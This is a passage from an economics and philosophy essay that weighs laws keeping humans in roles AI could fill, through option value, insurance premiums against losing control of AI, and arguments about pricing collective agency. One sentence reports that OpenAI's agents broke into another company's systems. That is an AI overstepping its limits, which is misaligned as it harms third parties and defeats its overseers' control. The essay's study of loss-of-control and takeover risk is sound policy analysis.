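However, suppose the trial reveals the truth only with probability p, and the government keeps the mandate for the remaining tasks if it learns nothing. The trial is then worth 0.6 + 7.2p, which exceeds the value of full delegation only if p is above 0.75. If learning were proportional to use, as in Gans's model, a trial on a tenth of the tasks would reveal the truth one time in ten and be worth only 1.3. The best choice would then be to delegate almost nine-tenths of the tasks at once.

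A small trial is enough to answer some questions. One covering 10,000 refusals of care could measure an error rate of 2 percent to within about 0.3 percentage points, and covering ten times as many would add little. But a small trial can't show what happens to a profession that has stopped doing the work, because reviewers who still handle nine-tenths of the files stay in practice.

Regulators can also learn from both wider use and the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model this with a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator. It also gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly, so it tends to scale up too fast.

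The policy they study is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may have spread by each date. As evidence arrives, the regulator raises the cap or leaves it unchanged. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and may go as slowly as it likes. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, with its current information.

Under such a rule, an insurer might be allowed to decide up to 10 percent of its refusals without a physician in the first year. If an audit found few errors, the cap might rise to 30 percent in the second year; otherwise it would stay at 10. The mandate for a human role would shrink as evidence of safety built up.

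Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem proves that no policy has a better worst case for society than the cap, across every way the firm might learn and every degree of excess enthusiasm that their model allows. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than control the technology directly, and the cap achieves the same result. If the firm knows more, the cap leaves it free only to go slower. A firm that is keener than society will hold back only when it has good reason to expect bad news, and society then gains from its caution.

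The second theorem is about whether the regulator will want to keep the policy later. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator has no alternative that is at least as good in every case and better in some. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best guarantee across all the firm's possible preferences and ways of learning. A scheme that added taxes or rewards below the cap might offer the same guarantee at first, but the regulator would later gain by changing them.

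These are strong results, but they assume a regulator who shares society's interests and can enforce the cap. Time-consistency removes the regulator's own reasons to change course, but it doesn't address lobbying or foreign rivals. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave where the limits should be, and who should set them, to democratic deliberation. They also think a well-known 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. They wrote this about six weeks before OpenAI noticed that its agents had broken into another company's systems.

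A defender worried about people losing their skills would also want a cap that never reaches 100 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap can rise until AI does everything, because their model has no term for this loss. Stopping the cap at 90 percent would leave enough work for trainees and their teachers.

### People who die during the wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues against delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because he thinks it could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette as others have, since about 170,000 people die every day.

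His calculation takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it now, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

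(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

A second model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. About 2.5 percent of people die in each year of delay. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that society should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

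where m₀ is the yearly death rate today, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19 percent. Another year of research would then lower it by about 2 percentage points, and about as many people would die who could otherwise have expected to benefit. The table applies the formula to different starting points.

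| Risk of extinction if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |

When research progresses slowly, launching early is often better because waiting achieves little. The wait is also short when research progresses quickly, because the launch soon becomes much safer.

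These deaths change the earlier reasoning about the cost ceiling. In the two-period example, the later gain from delegation cancels out because a government that waits also receives it, but people who die during the wait never receive it. If Bostrom is right about the benefits, each year of delay removes about 2.5 percent of the later gain for people alive today, and that loss should be counted in the forgone benefit. The deaths shouldn't get extra weight for being irreversible, because the forgone benefit already counts them in full.

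Bostrom finds that aversion to risk lengthens the best delay, as does caring less about the distant future if life after the launch is no better than life now. Expecting a much better life after the launch shortens it. His most useful variation assumes that safety research goes fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests during the pause can show how risky the system is, the plan should depend on their results. Bostrom adds that such tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on them.

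Pausing also carries risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how an AI company should pace its work, includes the risk from existing systems during a pause. A month's delay is worthwhile only if what the company learns reduces later risk by more than the risk it faces while waiting.

The results depend heavily on what would happen without superintelligence. Suppose ordinary medicine could raise remaining life expectancy to 200 years. With safety improving by 10 percent a year, under Bostrom's formula it would then be best to wait until the risk fell to about 4 percent instead of 19 percent. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer delay, but treats it as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

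The choice of whose interests count matters even more. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish their importance. Many people alive today also care about what happens after they die, so the future should carry some weight even if only existing people's interests count. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of extinction in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom offers a survey to support his view.

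Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, whereas a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence on everyone's behalf. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Adding up life-years also hides who gets them. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of people killed. A launch certain to kill 96 percent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass his first test, though few people would call it a success. The average would be 56 years per person (4 percent of 1,400), which is more than 40.

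Counting future generations favours delay, but not in every case. According to *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, the usual argument treats the harm to people alive today as negligible beside the loss of all future generations. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on such a view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. But in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, since civilisation faces other dangers while it waits. He found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

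Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls the timing, and a badly designed pause could push AI development into secrecy or become a permanent ban. Häggström calls the paper's stated focus on existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless policies that others may draw from the results. The complaint has some force, since the paper also sums up its findings as practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

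Rules that require humans in certain roles matter to this argument only if they delay superintelligence. Bostrom mentions employment laws that make layoffs harder among the policies that would probably slow AI progress a little. But a law that keeps physicians reviewing insurance claims would hardly delay superintelligence. How many deaths such a law would cause depends mainly on whether AI would make better decisions about care, which a trial could establish.

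### Building the power to act later

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy restrictions on AI for now and build up their ability to regulate it well if the need becomes clear. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how it would do so, that some government oversight will eventually be necessary, and that the capacity to provide it takes years to build.

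Most of their measures are meant to give governments information and skilled staff. AI companies would report to regulators on risks and safety tests, outside auditors would check the reports, and the law would protect employees who reveal dangers. Agencies would hire experts before they needed them. Legislators could also pass rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears. Winter and Bullock expect these measures to cost AI companies very little, so the forgone benefit would be close to zero.

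Winter and Bullock are much less restrained about public money, and would have governments spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They argue that the stakes would justify a measure many times over even if it had a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. Very large stakes raise the amount worth spending, but there is still a limit, which depends on how much each measure would improve the outcome. Winter and Bullock don't estimate that improvement.

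Libertarians object that a government with new powers will start to see reasons to use them. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't promise agencies will never abuse them, but expects companies to prefer competent regulation if the public suddenly demands action. One reader of the article points out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has handled much of American technology regulation, and that this may make it harder to build an expert staff. Another notes that governments will still have to decide when to use the powers they have built up.

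Radical optionality concerns the most advanced AI systems and catastrophic risks, and hardly addresses who does ordinary work. A government that followed it could know exactly how often an insurer's AI system wrongly refused care, and have full legal authority to order a return to human review. But if no reviewers were left, the order would achieve nothing for years. Officials could also lose their own skills if they relied on AI to read the companies' reports.

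Winter and Bullock's main reason for starting early is that governments that wait until the risks are unmistakable before building capacity will probably act too late. The same reason applies to this problem, because a medical school can't produce experienced physicians at short notice.

In the two-period example, state power and human capacity depend on each other. Suppose the government has a 90 percent chance of acting on bad news, but there is only a 30 percent chance that enough people could take the role back in time. If the two chances are independent, the chance of reversing the delegation is 27 percent, and the cost ceiling for a full mandate is about 8.8. Making the government certain to act lowers the ceiling only to 8.4. Raising the chance that people are ready to 90 percent instead lowers the ceiling to about 2.3. A country with both a capable government and a reserve of trained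 people could therefore let AI do most of the work and would have little reason to pay for a full mandate.

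## How much is it rational to pay for insurance against losing control?

The option-value argument depends on learning whether delegation is safe. If no evidence will ever show this, a government gains nothing by waiting. Defenders of mandates can still argue that keeping humans in control is a form of insurance. People insure their houses without expecting to learn anything, and they pay more in premiums than they expect to get back. A society might likewise accept a known cost every year to reduce a small chance of losing control of AI.

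### What a premium pays for

Suppose a household owns $400,000, including a house worth $300,000 that has a 1 percent chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $3,000, and economists call a premium of that size actuarially fair. Insurers add a margin, called the loading, to cover their expenses and profit. Households accept a loading because they are averse to risk. If equal percentage losses hurt the household equally at any level of wealth, which economists call logarithmic utility, it would pay up to about $5,500 for full cover.

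A mandate can make a loss less likely, but unlike this policy, it pays nothing afterward. If an insurer's AI system wrongly refuses care and no physicians are left to check it, the law that once required physicians provides no compensation.

In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the terms "self-insurance" and "self-protection" for this kind of spending. As Courbage, Rey and Treich explain in *Prevention and precaution*, self-insurance reduces the size of a loss, as a sprinkler system does in a fire, while self-protection reduces its probability, as a stronger lock does for burglary. Good brakes reduce both the chance of a crash and its severity. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to how countries protect their security.

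A rule that keeps people in a role is mainly self-protection. A reserve of trained reviewers is closer to self-insurance, because it limits the damage if delegation goes wrong. Nobody sells ordinary insurance against a whole society's loss of control, and probably nobody could, because the insurer would belong to the same society and its customers might no longer have courts to make it pay.

### Why cautious people may pay less for a lock

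Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that more risk-averse people always spend more on self-insurance but not always on self-protection. Someone who buys a lock and is burgled anyway ends up poorer than someone burgled without one. Very cautious people care most about that worst outcome, so they may not buy the lock.

Suppose someone with $100,000 might lose $90,000 and can pay to lower the chance of that loss by one percentage point. The expected saving is $900. The table shows the most that each of two people would pay for this reduction.

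| Change in the chance of loss | Risk-neutral person | Person with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 4% | $900 | $1,640 |
| From 95% to 94% | $900 | $240 |

Risk aversion supports paying extra for a mandate to keep humans in control of AI if losing control is unlikely, but it can count against paying extra if the loss is almost certain. A defender of the mandate who puts the probability at 5 percent can justify paying more than the expected loss, but one who thinks disaster is nearly inevitable may not be able to, because people would need their money after the disaster.

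A high probability has the opposite effect when the risk is fatal. People who expect to die value money less, so they will pay more to reduce the risk, which economists call the "dead-anyway effect". Loss of control could resemble either case. In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay wealthy and still have uses for money, so the burglary is the better comparison.

How much it is rational to spend also depends on when the payment comes. Economists call people prudent if they save more when their future is uncertain. Courbage and colleagues report that, for a loss with even odds, prudent people spend less on self-protection than risk-neutral people if the payment and the possible loss come together, but more if the payment comes first. A mandate fits the second case because its costs begin years before any loss of control.

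Doubts about whether a measure works can also make cautious people spend less on it, because the worst outcome is then to pay for protection that fails and suffer the loss anyway. For example, reviewers kept in reserve might turn out to be badly out of practice.

### Jones's estimate for AI

The best-known attempt to calculate what society should spend against catastrophic risks from AI is economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), which models the loss as death. Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Americans cut back their economic activity in response, at a cost of nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount for Covid. His earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter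 Klenow found that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a mortality risk of 0.44 percent.

He then uses the value that American agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. Spread over the next 20 years, that is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. People should pay at most that much to remove the whole risk, and less if the spending removes only part of it.

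Jones then builds a model in which people choose how much to spend before a single moment of danger. In a slightly simplified notation, the risk that remains is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)ⁿ]

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and n is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets δ₀ at 1 percent and both φ and ξ at one half, so spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The danger comes after ten years, and people discount the future at about 1 percent a year. A life is worth about 180 years of average consumption, and future generations count for nothing.

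People should spend on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more to them than a dollar of consumption. The table gives the optimal share of GDP to spend each year in Jones's model.

| Change to the baseline | Share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
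| A year's GDP eliminates four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Modest concern for future generations | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The average recommendation was 8.1 percent of GDP, but the best amount was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those with low risk or ineffective spending. In the baseline case, making spending a fifth as effective is enough to reduce the recommendation to zero.

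The recommended amounts look too high even with Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the model, which treats ten years of income as one unit but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. With both in years, the first dollar of spending buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount at the baseline is zero. If the risk is 5 percent instead of 1, the best amount under the corrected equation is about 8 percent of GDP a year. The simulated average comes from the same equation, so it is probably too high as well.

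The simpler calculation of $100,000 for a 1 percent risk doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show how much spending would reduce the risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls the argument incomplete without that information, and suggests that spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, would be easy to justify. That is about $290 for each American, so it would break even if it lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points. This is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that the spending would achieve it. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones also makes the case for spending 5 percent of GDP a year depend on "the effectiveness of such investment".

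Other economists have reached both higher and more cautious figures. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that a planner would give up at least 70 percent of yearly consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The planner would give up so much because it expects endless prosperity if all goes well. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more prevention than governments now pay for, but still limits spending to a level voters could accept.

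### What critics say about the estimate

Gans, whose model of learning by doing favours earlier adoption in some cases, published a short response to Jones's work. He argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that society won't do this because AI is too valuable. But he thinks this value also reduces the danger. The usual fear is that such an AI would kill people because it saw them as a threat to its existence, and he argues that people have little reason to threaten something so useful to them.

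This argument applies to only one route to catastrophe. People might still try to shut down a valuable system if it behaved dangerously, and Gans himself thinks that malicious people using AI deserve more attention. His argument also does little to reassure anyone worried about control. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence because AI is so useful that nobody will give it up. When asked whether he would accept being ruled by a superintelligence instead of by humans, Gans answered, "have you seen those humans?" Someone who shares that view would pay nothing for a mandate, however likely it was to work.

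His point about slowing down does matter for the price, because if a slowdown is the main form of protection, its cost is the benefits people forgo, which could be far larger than a research budget. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, similarly doubts that spending on safety can be separated from the pace of AI development. The forgone benefits may include lives saved. In the August slides, Jones recalls earlier work on an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. In that work, fairly risk-averse people should accept at most about a 2 percent risk of extinction for the growth alone, but around 25 percent if the AI also halves death rates.

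Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses spending on asteroid defense to gauge what governments actually pay to prevent extinction. She estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to lower the chance of a deadly impact over ten years by about 12 in a million. With a population of 340 million, that implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

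Low spending doesn't prove that people value survival so little. Chevalier notes that voters may misjudge tiny probabilities, and that each country can leave the cost of protection to others. She expects this second problem to be worse for AI, because a country that holds back gives up immediate economic gains. Asteroid defence also has a technology that works, since NASA changed an asteroid's path in 2022, whereas it is much less clear what the money would buy for AI.

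### When the loss is control instead of life

Lashkari points out that some catastrophes, such as the concentration of economic and political power, needn't end in death. Jones's method needs two changes to cover this kind of loss.

Economists infer the value of a life largely from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. No comparable wage data exist for a small chance that a society will lose control of its future, so the same value can't simply be applied to that loss. People who survived it would also keep some of what makes life worth living, so most people would probably value the loss at less than the $10 million used for a life. How much less is a guess, and people disagree about whether control can have a money value at all.

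*The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) is about goods that money can't replace, such as good health, a friend's life or freedom of speech. For most such goods, the right value for judging protection lies between the most that people would pay to avoid the loss and the least that would fully compensate them for it. Someone who would pay $400,000 to keep control, but would want $3 million to accept losing it, should therefore use a figure between the two. The paper also shows that people will usually buy less than full insurance for an irreplaceable good, even at a fair price, because extra money benefits them less once the good is gone. Low demand for insurance therefore doesn't show that people don't want protection from the loss itself.

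Control may also be recoverable, as death is not. As with option value, a loss that people can reverse justifies a smaller payment.

### A premium for keeping control

For a rough calculation, suppose losing control is a tenth as bad as losing one's life, or $1 million a person, about 18 years of average American consumption. Suppose also that the probability of losing control is 5 percent, and that a full set of mandates for human roles would remove a fifth of that risk. The mandates would then prevent an expected loss of $10,000 a person.

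premium = value of the loss × probability × share of the risk removed

The result is $1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.2, or $10,000 a person, which over ten years is $1,000 a year, or about 1.2 percent of GDP per head. This is a ceiling on what the mandates may cost, so a cheaper way to remove the same risk would still be better. Defenders also can't add it to the ceiling from option value, because both include the same avoided loss.

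The $10,000 is the fair price and includes no margin for risk aversion. For someone with logarithmic utility and lifetime resources of $2 million, it would be worth paying up to about $13,300. Risk aversion adds about a third to the price, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

| Change to one input | Premium per person per year | Share of GDP per head |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 1.2% |
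| Control worth a hundredth of a life | $100 | 0.1% |
| Control worth as much as life | $10,000 | 12% |
| Life valued as in asteroid defence | $75 | 0.1% |
| Probability of 1% | $200 | 0.2% |
| Probability of 16% | $3,200 | 3.8% |
| Mandates remove 1% of the risk | $50 | 0.1% |
| Mandates remove half the risk | $2,500 | 2.9% |
| Mandates remove none of the risk | $0 | 0% |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so halving any of them halves the premium. The value of control has the widest plausible range of the inputs here, and raising it from a hundredth of a life to a whole life raises the premium a hundredfold. Surveying people about what they would give up to keep control could narrow that range, although the answers would be rough.

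There are at least surveys on the probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. But the survey question combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the risk of losing control alone may be lower. The question also set no deadline. If the 5 percent were spread evenly over a century, about half a percentage point would fall in the next decade, and the premium for that decade would drop to about $100 a year.

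Forecasts also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median answer for 2050 was 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. These forecasts are about mass deaths, so they can't establish the probability of losing control either.

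The share of the risk that mandates remove is the estimate with the least evidence. The one-fifth used in the example is an assumption, and none of the surveys covered it. The share could be close to zero if reviewers approve decisions without reading them, or if the danger comes mainly from countries without mandates. A defender of mandates could instead start from their cost and work out how much of the risk they would have to remove to justify it.

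By Misch and colleagues' estimate, mandates that block 15 percent of AI's near-term gains cost about 0.17 percent of output a year. For an American, that is about $145 a year, or $1,450 over ten years. With the other inputs unchanged, the mandates would be worth this cost if they removed just 3 percent of the risk. If they slowed growth by one percentage point a year, they would cost an average of about 5 percent of output a year over the decade, or roughly $43,000 a person in total. To be worth that cost, they would have to remove more than four-fifths of the risk, which is hard to believe any set of mandates could do.

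A single law's insurance value depends on how much of the risk it removes. Suppose a national version of California's rule on physician review removed one ten-thousandth of the risk of losing control. The rule would be worth 50 cents a person each year, or $170 million across the country. In the earlier hypothetical case, keeping physician review cost $10 a claim after counting the risk to patients, so $170 million would cover 17 million claims a year. If the rule applied to many more claims than that, its defenders would need to show that it does more to preserve control, or that physicians prevent more harm to patients, than the example assumed.

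## Can cost-benefit analysis price the loss of collective agency?

The insurance premium for keeping humans in control depended heavily on the money value assigned to control, which was a guess. Some philosophers' arguments imply that better measurement would not help, because people's shared power to set their society's direction isn't the kind of thing that has a price. Even the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose model of gradual adoption weighs delay against damage in units of output, has argued in a lecture for the Global Priorities Institute that human agency is a fundamental value and that AI threatens it.

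### What citizens judge and what consumers want

The philosopher Mark Sagoff made the case against pricing shared values in a book about forests, rivers and pollution. Keat (1994) explains in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* that Sagoff thinks most people have two roles. As consumers, they pursue what they want for themselves and don't need to justify it. As citizens, they judge what would be right for the whole community, giving reasons and listening to other people's, and their judgments can be mistaken.

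Economists who ask people what they would pay to protect a river treat the answers as wants. Sagoff calls this a category mistake. He compares it to a court that asks jurors which verdict they would prefer before they hear any evidence, and then calculates which verdict has the greater net benefit. Nobody would accept the result as a finding of guilt, however accurate the survey.

The same problem could arise with a human-role mandate. Imagine a town of 100 people deciding whether officials or an AI system should rule on housing applications. Sixty people want to keep the officials and would each pay $10 to do so. Forty want the AI system and would each pay $20. The payments come to $600 for the officials and $800 for the AI system, so cost-benefit analysis favours delegation although most residents oppose it. The forty may be willing to pay more only because they are richer. Someone also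 chose to add up payments instead of holding a vote, and residents weren't asked about that choice in the survey.

Sagoff's essay *Environmental Economics* presents economists with a dilemma. Judgments about the common good don't belong in a sum of personal benefits, because they aren't about personal benefit. But leaving them out ignores the terms in which people usually argue about public policy. A review of his later book *Price, Principle and the Environment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes how economists avoid this dilemma. They define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. If Sagoff thinks it is bad to cut down old forests, he prefers that they remain, so cutting them down makes him worse off by definition.

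Kopp defends this step in a reply also titled *Environmental Economics*. People have preferences about how their society behaves, just as they do about coffee and cars, and they can be personally worse off when they act against their principles. They also trade those principles against other things. Kopp gives to charity on principle, but he gives less when money is short because he also has a duty to his children. The same approach works for goods that everyone holds in common. Economists routinely add up what each person would pay for clean air, and residents who vote to tax themselves to protect their surroundings show, without a survey, something of how much they value them.

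Kopp shows that individuals weigh their principles against costs, but not that a community should do so by adding up payments, which give rich people more say. Sagoff's contrast between citizens and consumers also has a weakness, because, as Keat points out, the pursuit of consumption is itself a value that people share and can defend in public. Citizens therefore have to settle the conflict between it and their other values. For example, a voter might support delegation because shorter waits for housing would be good for the town. Keat adds that the jury example is convincing only because trials have rules about what counts as evidence. A public debate about a mandate would also need some agreement on what is relevant, and the forgone benefit would surely count.

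### Goods that people misunderstand if they sell them

Another argument concerns what it means to put something up for sale. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang (2001) imagines a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end a close friendship. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, a real friend would refuse the offer and resent it. Raz thinks this response is part of what friendship is, so a person who lacks it has some other kind of relationship.

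Raz concludes that friends must regard friendship and money as incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. If friendship were worth more than money, he argues, people would be willing to buy friends, and they aren't.

Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of value. She holds that something is good if it is rational to respond to it with a favourable attitude, such as love, respect or awe, and that a comparison between two goods is true only if making it would serve some practical purpose. Because of the respect that certain goods deserve, she argues, we have no good reason to weigh them against money, so no such comparison is true.

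Collective agency seems to fit this pattern. Democracies ban the sale of votes even when buyer and seller are both willing, partly because a citizen who sells a vote treats a share in governing as private property. A people that sold its power to govern itself for a higher income would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

Chang's main reply to Raz is that incommensurability is symmetrical. If friendship is incommensurable with money, money is just as incommensurable with friendship, so believing that they are incommensurable can't express a special regard for friendship. She also argues that judging a friendship to be worth more than a dollar surely doesn't stop someone from being a friend. Against Anderson, she argues that comparisons which look silly in the abstract become useful when somebody has to choose. For example, a judge has to rank a comic verse against subway graffiti when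 both are entered in the same youth art contest. A legislature that must keep or repeal a mandate is in the same position as that judge.

Chang thinks that people who call two goods incomparable often mean that one is far better than the other, as when a critic calls a pianist's performance incomparable. Defenders of mandates probably mean this when they call control incomparable with other goods. If so, they are still comparing control with those goods, and we can ask how much better they think it is.

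Raz leaves room for many trades. He doesn't think people betray a friendship by moving away for a better-paid job, even if they would never take cash to drop the friend. Many people would refuse any sum to let someone die but would spend only a limited amount to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine. A government that took a technology company's money to abolish human judges would be selling control directly, whereas a health service that lets AI read X-rays so that patients get treatment sooner is balancing control against another public good. Most disputes about human-role mandates resemble the X-ray case, where Raz's objection is weakest.

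### People who stop missing what they lost

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined how people's wants shrink to fit what they can have, as when the fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. They form without the person noticing, so someone who has them may be satisfied.

Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), where he discussed a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers questioned said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 percent of the widows, who were generally more deprived. Sen concluded that people who have learned to expect little may report contentment, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they are doing.

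Cost-benefit analysis could favor keeping humans in control at first, then oppose restoring that control once people have adapted to losing it. Suppose that mandates to keep people running their institutions cost $300 per person each year in forgone benefits. While people still run those institutions, they would pay an average of $1,000 a year to continue, so the mandates easily pass a cost-benefit test. The government repeals them anyway. Twenty years later, many adults have never known anything else, and the average person would pay only $100 a year to get control back, so restoring the mandates fails the test. Both analyses measure people's preferences correctly, but the second relies on preferences that delegation to AI produced.

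Review dates, which the option-value argument supports, don't solve this problem by themselves. If reviewers checked only whether people were content, they might approve any loss of control, however large. They would also have to test whether people could still take back control of decisions.

Economists reply that the alternative is paternalism. Kopp writes that, for them, the ultimate test of what is good for someone is what that person wants. If officials may discount wants that they consider adapted, they can overrule almost anyone. The objection is especially awkward for defenders of collective agency, because they would override what the public wants in order to protect its power to get what it wants.

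People who have always dealt with human officials may also have adapted to them, and value them partly because they have never had an alternative. Elster distinguished adaptation from learning, and suggested that adapted wants tend to reverse when the lost option returns, whereas wants based on experience tend to last. For example, few people who have dialled their own calls would want switchboard operators back. A government could apply this test by restoring human decision-making in some districts for a year and then asking residents which system they preferred, but only if enough trained people remained to run it.

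Analysts can also use the values people held before they lost control. The adaptation argument is a good reason to distrust valuations made after the loss, but it doesn't show that earlier ones are meaningless.

### Power that is used kindly

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, with no effective check, even if that power is never used. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may let the slave do anything, but the slave still acts by permission. Pettit calls the absence of such power non-domination.

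For Pettit, people lose their freedom once they can no longer overrule AI systems, however well the systems then treat them. The insurance formula has no term for this wrong. An analyst who counts only bad outcomes will lower the probability of a loss as the systems become more reliably benevolent, and will set the premium at zero if they are certain to treat people well.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the more traditional view that freedom is the absence of interference, answer that the loss of freedom depends on how likely interference is. A master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom. If the slave has to flatter the master to be left alone, some courses of action are already closed to the slave, and an ordinary measure of freedom includes that loss. On this view, a separate entry for domination would count the same loss twice.

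A reader can agree with Pettit without concluding that domination outweighs everything. Pettit treats non-domination as a goal for the state to promote, and he says that domination can vary in intensity and in how many choices it covers. A state might accept a little unchecked power in one area to remove much more in another, comparing the two without pricing either.

Pettit's argument also supports some mandates better than others. A human physician who works for an insurer still has arbitrary power over patients if nobody can challenge her refusals. The remedy is a check on that power, such as a right to reasons, an appeal, and a way to remove whoever decides badly. Rules like Article 14, which require that people be able to override a system, come closer to providing such a check than rules that merely reserve a job for a person. If an AI system has no will of its own, the dominating party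 may be the company that trains it, and an overseer employed by that company is a weak check.

### What people pay to decide for themselves

Some economists have measured the value of control by observing what people give up for it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired participants as principal and agent. Whoever held the right to decide chose a project and a level of effort, and the effort determined the chance of success. The principal could keep this right or pass it to the agent, and had to state the lowest effort by the agent at which they would pass it on. A principal who cared only about payoffs would set this minimum at the level where keeping control and giving it up were equally attractive.

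The experimenters then turned the two situations into lotteries with the same chances and payoffs but no decision to make. If participants had placed no value on control itself, they should have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the lottery based on giving up control about 17 percent more. This difference measures how much they valued making the decision themselves, because they had required a better gamble before they would give it up.

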